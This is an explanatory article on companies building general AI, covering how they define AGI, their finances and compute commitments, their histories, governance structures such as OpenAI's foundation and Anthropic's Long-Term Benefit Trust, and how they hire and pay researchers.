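# Companies building general AI: staffing, strategy and safety commitments

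## What general-AI companies are and how they arose

A general-AI company is a privately funded company that says it is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. The best-known general-AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They began as small research groups, and nearly all of them say they want AGI to benefit humanity. Meanwhile, they sell the AI they have already built, and few industries have grown as fast as that business has since about 2020.

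### What the terms mean

The companies describe their goal differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a series of levels. At the second, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and at the top level, superintelligence, the system outperforms everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he described in a 2024 essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the stated corporate purpose mentions only "advanced AI".

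The differences between these definitions matter if anyone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's definition covers economically valuable work, including physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, while DeepMind's excludes physical work, so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

The companies all build much the same thing, a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. They train it in two stages. In pretraining, developers run huge quantities of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make it gradually better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, since it may continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn the model into a product by training it further on examples of good answers,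 on ratings of its own answers, and by trial and error on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage.

Both stages use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres, and so does every answer the finished model gives a customer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model soon loses that status. Anthropic's Mythos was a frontier model in the first half of 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, some for under $50 a run.

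### The business cycle

More compute has so far reliably produced better models, but it is expensive, so companies raise money from investors to buy chips or sign long contracts with data centre owners. A company uses some of that compute to train a new model and the rest to run models for paying customers. Revenue covers part of the next round of spending, and investors cover the rest, mostly because of what a more capable model might earn later. The company then trains that model at greater cost and repeats the process.

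According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's October 2026 filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The headline loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the company's operations brought in more cash than they used for the first time, by $3.9 billion.

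Anthropic's business is thriving, but the company has also committed to large future payments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts them at $441 billion. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, as does Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. The two totals presumably count different things. At the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, the lower total equals about six and a half years of revenue and the higher about twelve. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the payments are not all due at once but are fixed, while customers can leave at any time. Five customers supply about a quarter of revenue, and nearly half of revenue passes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users.

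This ties a research goal to commercial growth. A company that has signed such contracts can pay for them only if its revenue keeps multiplying, which requires models that at least match its rivals'. Training more slowly therefore risks insolvency. In June, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as having spent much of the past year outdoing each other with new models to win business customers and justify their valuations. Mowshowitz, a critic who thinks the filing plays down the danger, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, Anthropic's most ambitious research goal is also how it plans to meet its costs.

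The cycle affects some companies less than others. Anthropic could slow down for a while using its own $131 billion. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's profits.

### The early field

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the price as $650 million.

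Others had the same idea at about the same time. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in San Francisco, also in 2010, and raised tens of millions of dollars. They planned to automate increasingly general tasks with robots until they reached AGI. Marek Rosa, a computer game developer, put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI in Prague in 2014. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded that GoodAI promised general AI "as fast as possible" on its website, while also insisting that building it was not a race.

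OpenAI followed in December 2015, the first of these companies to define itself in opposition to another. That May, in an email that later came out in their lawsuit, Sam Altman had told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. Musk has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, struck him as careless about the danger. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as a nonprofit with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others, on pledges of $1 billion, and announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, explaining that it would need to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff.

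The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, took two censuses of the field. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active AGI project in the world, using technical surveys, the field's own journal and conference proceedings, web searches and online lists. In its summary of the results, the institute counted 45 projects in 30 countries and said most of the projects were not active on safety.

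For the second census, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to their search. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth since the 2017 census came from the new search methods. Two-thirds of the newly listed projects turned up only because of them, and when the team applied them to 2017 as well, that year's total rose from 45 to 70.

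They then sorted the 72 by what each said it was for. A project could have more than one goal:

| Stated goal | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Benefit to humanity | 38 |
| Knowledge, or the intellectual achievement itself | 26 |
| Benefit to advanced biological or machine beings | 5 |
| Profit | 3 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 |
| Benefit to animals | 3 |
| None found | 18 |

Companies tended to talk about humanity and universities about knowledge. Only three projects said they wanted profit, although 45 belonged to profit-making companies. The coders counted only explicit statements, so the table can't show what drove the projects.

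Fitzgerald and colleagues could classify only 34 projects by their approach to safety. They rated 18 as active, meaning that the project had some dedicated safety effort. Another 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The count of 18 is generous, because it includes a company that described its AI as trustworthy and explainable and a French robotics group that researched safety when robots and people interact. Neither is close to studying how to control a system more capable than its makers.

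The survey also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were building AGI. There were too many to review individually, and experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that their picture of the field would look substantially different if it could, and every leading general-AI company now relies on deep learning.

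Many of the projects on the 2020 list have since ended, been bought or changed direction. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects run from Lausanne, both of which have ended. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022. The newsletter Import AI (2022) said Vicarious had spent the better part of a decade trying to build superintelligence. One team went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robot-software company, and a smaller one to DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. GoodAI turned to software agents built on large language models, then announced in *Prometheus* (2025) that it was spinning out a business in autonomous drone swarms.

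The companies have also grown. In 2020, "large" meant about 50 or more full-time staff, while Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026. Baum was particularly worried about what he called profit-R&D synergy, when long-term work on AGI starts to earn money in the short term, because companies would then have more reason to resist regulation. The 2020 survey found hints of this synergy, and Anthropic's accounts provide much stronger evidence of it.

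### Founders who left, and founders who came late

Anthropic was also founded by people who had left another company. Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, started it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees, with safety as its declared emphasis. He later told an interviewer that it is unproductive to argue for your own vision inside someone else's company, and better to take people you trust and build it yourself.

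After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, new companies appeared more quickly. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023 to put its researchers and compute behind one effort. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023. He said it would try to understand the universe, and accused OpenAI of becoming a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. xAI later became part of SpaceX, his rocket company.

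Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in its board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. He left the following year and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company still needs investors, who by the spring of 2025 valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product on sale. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. She complained that knowledge of how to train frontier models was concentrated in a few laboratories and that outsiders could not easily adapt the models to their own needs.

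Meta was already a large company when Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, after a disappointing model release, and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In China, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019, and hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its stated aim. Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers started in Paris that year, fits the category least well. It aimed to give Europe its own developer and to publish models anyone could download, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said he does not believe in AGI.

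Of these ten ventures, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI clearly began with people who did not trust an existing developer to build AGI. Safe Superintelligence probably belongs with them, though Sutskever has said little in public about his reasons. The other six have different origins, but two of the three leading companies fit the pattern. Each such departure has added a competitor to the race that worried the founder, because a founder who leaves to build AGI more carefully needs a frontier model to have any influence, and therefore needs compute, investors and customers.

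### Late 2026

The leading companies are going public. SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, and press reports collected by Nolan put its target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing to list in the autumn, but Parekh wrote in October that the listing was expected in 2027.

Parekh also judged that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the leading brand "for now". That qualification is sensible, because Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown, and he thought the company had struggled against OpenAI and others over the summer. Google DeepMind is still part of Alphabet and Meta's laboratory is part of Meta, so neither has to sell its own shares.

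In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute picked nine leading companies to grade: these four, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Of these nine, only DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, then called Facebook, had projects on the 2020 list. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully at Alibaba that year and found no sign that it was working on AGI.

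## Who controls the company and its mission

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders who want higher profits can therefore elect directors who will pursue them. If the company has promised to benefit humanity, its shareholders may one day want something that the promise rules out. General-AI companies have tried several legal forms to deal with this conflict.

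### The legal forms

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and the law obliges them to use its money for its stated purpose. If they don't, the state's attorney general can take them to court. But a nonprofit can't sell shares, so it has to rely on donations and whatever it earns.

OpenAI raises money through a capped-profit company that a nonprofit controls. Investors keep the profits up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that cap goes to the nonprofit.

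A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Shareholders still elect the board. Under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the purpose, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is $30 billion, so its stock market listing made it far easier to qualify. These suits are still hard to win, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The legal form protects directors who put the mission first, but it does little to make other directors do so.

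Under an independent trust, outsiders with no financial stake hold a special share that lets them elect some of the directors. A research unit inside a listed company has no legal protection for its mission beyond what the parent chooses to give it.

| Form | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can sue over the mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit (OpenAI, 2015–2019) | The sitting directors | The board | The state attorney general, and occasionally a donor |
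| Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | The nonprofit's sitting directors | The nonprofit's board | As for a nonprofit |
| Public benefit corporation (xAI, 2023–2024) | Shareholders | The board | Shareholders, in Delaware only those with a large enough stake |
| Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit (OpenAI since 2025) | The nonprofit | The company's board, which the nonprofit can replace | The attorney general and large enough shareholders |
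| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | The trust elects four directors and shareholders three | The board | Large enough shareholders |
| Unit of a listed company (Google DeepMind) | The parent's shareholders elect the parent's board | The parent's management | Nobody |

### OpenAI's board and the November 2023 crisis

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had promised about $13 billion in total by 2023, without getting a board seat.

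On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't need investors' permission, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

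Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Even Sutskever signed the staff letter. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

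Accounts differ on the reason for the dismissal. Fortune says it was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the two explanations overlap, because the board needed information it could trust to oversee safety.

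### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities' assets and could have challenged it. That October, OpenAI converted the business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26% of the shares.

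The attorneys general attached conditions. In its agreement with California, OpenAI agreed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures, including halting a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas the law ordinarily requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its mission against shareholders' returns.

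However, the two boards share many members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she also thought it would be hard for directors who sit on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI partly addresses this concern by having the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, also serves only on that board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

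### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk went to court as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was trying to slow down a competitor to his company xAI.

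The case reached trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal (2026) gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding immediately and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

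Musk announced an appeal and correctly noted that neither the judge nor the jury had decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promise. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI behaved properly, but it does show how hard it is for a private person, even one as rich as Musk, to enforce a charitable mission. In practice, that leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who chose to negotiate.

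### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014, and they later spent years asking for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring and planned instead to have a board made up mostly of senior Google executives review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and paid for its researchers and compute.

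Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through special shares. Alphabet's management can replace Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

Unilever set a precedent for what DeepMind wanted when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and let the company keep an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in response. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the directors "couldn't easily be removed" whatever damage they did to Unilever, and called the arrangement ill-considered. Unilever bypassed the board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local firm. An independent board can evidently cost its parent company a lot of money, which would be a good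 reason for Google to refuse one.

A public benefit corporation, whose legal form includes a public mission, can drop that status if its controlling shareholder loses interest in the mission. Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC revealed the change more than a year later. xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Musk, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

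### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to address that weakness. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic planned from the start for the trust's power over the board to grow until it could select a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, traces it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful.

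The founders had no extra votes of their own until the company prepared to list. Anthropic then created a special share to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The registration statement of 26 October 2026, the S-1, sets out both powers, and the shares began trading on 19 November. There are five classes:

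| Class | Holder | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, and anyone else with ordinary shares | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including three of the seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
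| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's seven founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the company's equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for its public mission. At that ratio, the founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and can do so without losing any control.

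Any four of the seven founders who will control Anthropic can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, the founders' votes follow those of the public shareholders. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, has no say in this vote. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the seven may also name successors in a confidential ranking, so public shareholders may not know who is next in line.

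Founder control ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, explains that the founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing. The board then splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, notes that companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one meeting.

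The trust has no end date. According to 凤凰网, after founder control ends, the trust could end if holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or if the trustees decide to leave and the board approves. The earlier rules were less clear. Before the S-1, AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It stressed how little Anthropic had published, and said the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), examined the company's charter as it stood just before the listing and found no way in it for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent. But the trust also has a separate agreement, which was still secret in early October, and loops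 presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

In a widely held company, 85 percent is close to impossible to reach without the largest holders. The easier way to overrule the trustees is through the seat of one of the trust's four directors, who has a special "designated" status. When the trustees appoint that director, or remove him or her without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on that committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

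So the trust can fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and Anthropic's employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### A disagreement over one model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. The trustees want to hold it back for six months, but all seven founders want to sell it now.

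The trustees could start by asking the company to wait. The founders can refuse because, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, had described the trust as able to block important decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to warn the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Selling access to a model probably would not count.

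The trustees would then turn to the board. It isn't clear that management would bring the decision to the board unprompted. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. But a Delaware board can generally overrule its executives, so four of the seven votes would be enough to delay the release.

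The trustees may not have four votes, because the directors they elect owe their duties to the company and can disagree with them. One seat was also empty in late October. loops identified it as one of the trust's seats, vacant since a director resigned in May. If the other three trust directors voted for a delay and the three remaining board members voted against it, the vote would be tied. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director without a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided whether to delay his own company's product. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again at the listing, and whether the tie-break survived matters a great deal while a seat is empty.

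Suppose next that the trustees fill the empty seat and replace any of their directors who won't support a delay. The founders can't use their 50.1% to stop this, since only the trust votes on these four seats. But if one of the changes concerns the designated director, the nominating committee can object and call the employee vote. The founders don't take part in that vote, but they employ everyone who does, and most employees presumably own shares that would gain from the release. Many employees also joined Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety, so the result is hard to predict.

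If the employees side with the founders, the trustees have only three votes and the model goes on sale. If they side with the trustees, or the committee never objects, the board can order the delay. It can also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive if he refuses to carry it out, although the founders' share would keep him on the board. Investors could sue over the lost revenue, but the company's legal form protects directors who weighed the public purpose in good faith. The founders couldn't rewrite the charter alone, because under Delaware law the board has to propose a change before shareholders vote on it.

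The trustees can therefore win, but finding a director and holding an employee vote might take weeks or months, while executives can release a model in a day. Unless sympathetic directors are on the board beforehand, the trustees will probably be arguing about a product that customers already use.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides on a release, but the foundation's committee can halt it without first changing any board's membership.

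### Do these structures bind?

People who think a nonprofit's legal control over an AI company is more than a formality can point to the first day of OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Four of the nonprofit's directors, who held virtually no shares, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman with immediate effect. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake but no vote on the decision.

People who doubt that legal control is enough can point to the next four days. The directors kept their legal powers throughout but gave in because the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. No legal form in use at these companies prevents a board with full voting control from losing its staff.

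Anthropic's trustees would face a similar threat if the founders walked out. Anthropic's large cash reserves should help, because they make it less dependent on one investor than OpenAI was on Microsoft. Its employee vote might also help, since staff who disagree with the trust could use it instead of resigning. 凤凰网 relays a less flattering reading, that Anthropic has written the employee power that defeated OpenAI's board into its own rules. Both readings seem right, because the vote makes a revolt less likely by letting employees win some disputes without one.

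The choice of trustees also matters. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to select the first of them. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, but none of the four trustees in October is known mainly for work on it. They were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, all accomplished and probably hard to bully. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the appointments support his view. Trustees with these backgrounds would be more likely to act over an accounting scandal than over a disputed safety test.

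The 2023 crisis is an imperfect test of this, because the board tried to remove a popular leader without giving staff a convincing reason. Delaying one model is a much smaller demand, and employees who would leave with a dismissed founder might well accept a six-month wait, especially if the trustees could explain the danger.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had to face investors and staff without outside support. The company has since made written commitments to California about the foundation's powers, so the state's attorney general could go to court if the company ignored an order to halt a release. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the dispute, and Aprill complains that companies like OpenAI have to disclose very little about how they govern themselves.

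## Hiring, pay and movement of researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model, and AI companies compete hard for those who have. This gives researchers some power over their employers. OpenAI's staff could defeat its board in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. However, researchers' pay gives them good reasons not to use this power.

### Headcounts

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The other figures below are older, and most come from the press. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's total and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026. CNBC reported the figure for Meta's laboratory after a round of job cuts, and The Wall Street Journal reported the figure for Safe Superintelligence. Business Insider's figure for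 xAI covers only data annotators, who write and grade training examples. The DeepMind figure is a rough press estimate, and the DeepSeek figure is the number of contributors named in the technical report on DeepSeek's V3 model.

| Company | Staff | Date | Who is included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,000 | 2025 | Everyone |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | September 2026 | Everyone |
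| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | Everyone |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Everyone |
| xAI | just over 1,000 | September 2025 | Data annotators only |
| DeepSeek | about 200 | December 2024 | Contributors to one model, roughly 150 of them in research and engineering |
| Safe Superintelligence | about 20 | Spring 2025 | Everyone |

Many of OpenAI's staff are not researchers. When the company gave special bonuses to its researchers and engineers in August 2025, about 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of its workforce. Its British subsidiary does both research and sales. The subsidiary's accounts show that it spent £117.8 million on research and development in 2025, when its administrative expenses were £264.1 million (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

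### Pay

Researchers get a salary and sometimes a bonus, but most of their pay is usually equity. It comes as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or stock units, which are promises of shares. Both normally vest over about four years, meaning the employee gradually gains ownership, and anyone who leaves early loses whatever hasn't vested. New staff at technology companies traditionally wait a year before anything vests. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in 2025 and then abolished it, which made joining less risky.

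Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the companies arrange tender offers, in which outside investors buy shares from staff at an agreed price. OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic launched an offer of $5 billion to $6 billion for current and former employees, at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic's stock market listing gave staff little chance to sell. Existing holders supplied fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to the company's announcement of the $83 share price (Anthropic, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* covers what staff may do with their remaining shares.

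In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting its researchers, OpenAI awarded retention bonuses of hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, paid in instalments over two years. These may partly explain the pay reported in OpenAI's British accounts, where salaries average £794,000 per employee and share awards add about £1.5 million more. The salary figure is based on an average headcount of 110 in a year when the office was growing fast, and the accounts don't separate researchers from salespeople.

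Anthropic has disclosed enough to work out three different averages, with the first two totals coming from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026):

| Measure | Total | Per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expense for share awards, third quarter of 2026 | $1.07 billion | $202,000 |
| Future expense for stock units already granted | $32.3 billion | $6.1 million |
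| Options and stock units at the $83 listing price | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |

The top row covers only three months, and accountants generally value an award on the day the company grants it, regardless of later changes in the share price. The bottom row uses the listing price, which is much higher than the price at which most of the awards were worth roughly as much as a normal salary supplement.

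Hardly anyone's holding is likely to be close to the $43.9 million average. Options make up more than 60% of the pool, with an average purchase price of just $2.91 a share. Companies normally set that price at the share's value on the day of the grant, so most of the options must date from when Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its present value and had far fewer employees. An early engineer could have hundreds of millions of dollars, while someone who joined this summer could have far less than the average. The stock units are worth another $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee, but none had vested by 19 November, so their owners have to stay to collect them.

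Anthropic can afford very large pay packages. Fried (2026) calculates in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that its revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee, slightly less than the chipmaker Nvidia's. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about nine times its expense for share awards. A researcher who cut that spending by 1% would save the company almost $100 million every quarter, so even an enormous pay package can make commercial sense.

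### How companies take each other's researchers

Meta made the most famous offers in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people could get such sums, and that the terms were more complicated than a bonus. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a researcher in his twenties. Meta hired at least ten researchers from OpenAI that summer, as well as Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence.

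Companies also make deals with start-ups mainly to hire their staff. Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot developer, about $650 million in 2024, mostly to license its technology, and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of his colleagues. Google paid $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design that most language models use. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Each start-up remained a separate company, which makes such deals quicker than full takeovers and less likely to attract competition regulators.

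On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. Thinking Machines dismissed Zoph the same day, and the companies gave conflicting accounts of why. By the next day, at least two more researchers were reportedly leaving Thinking Machines, one of them for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

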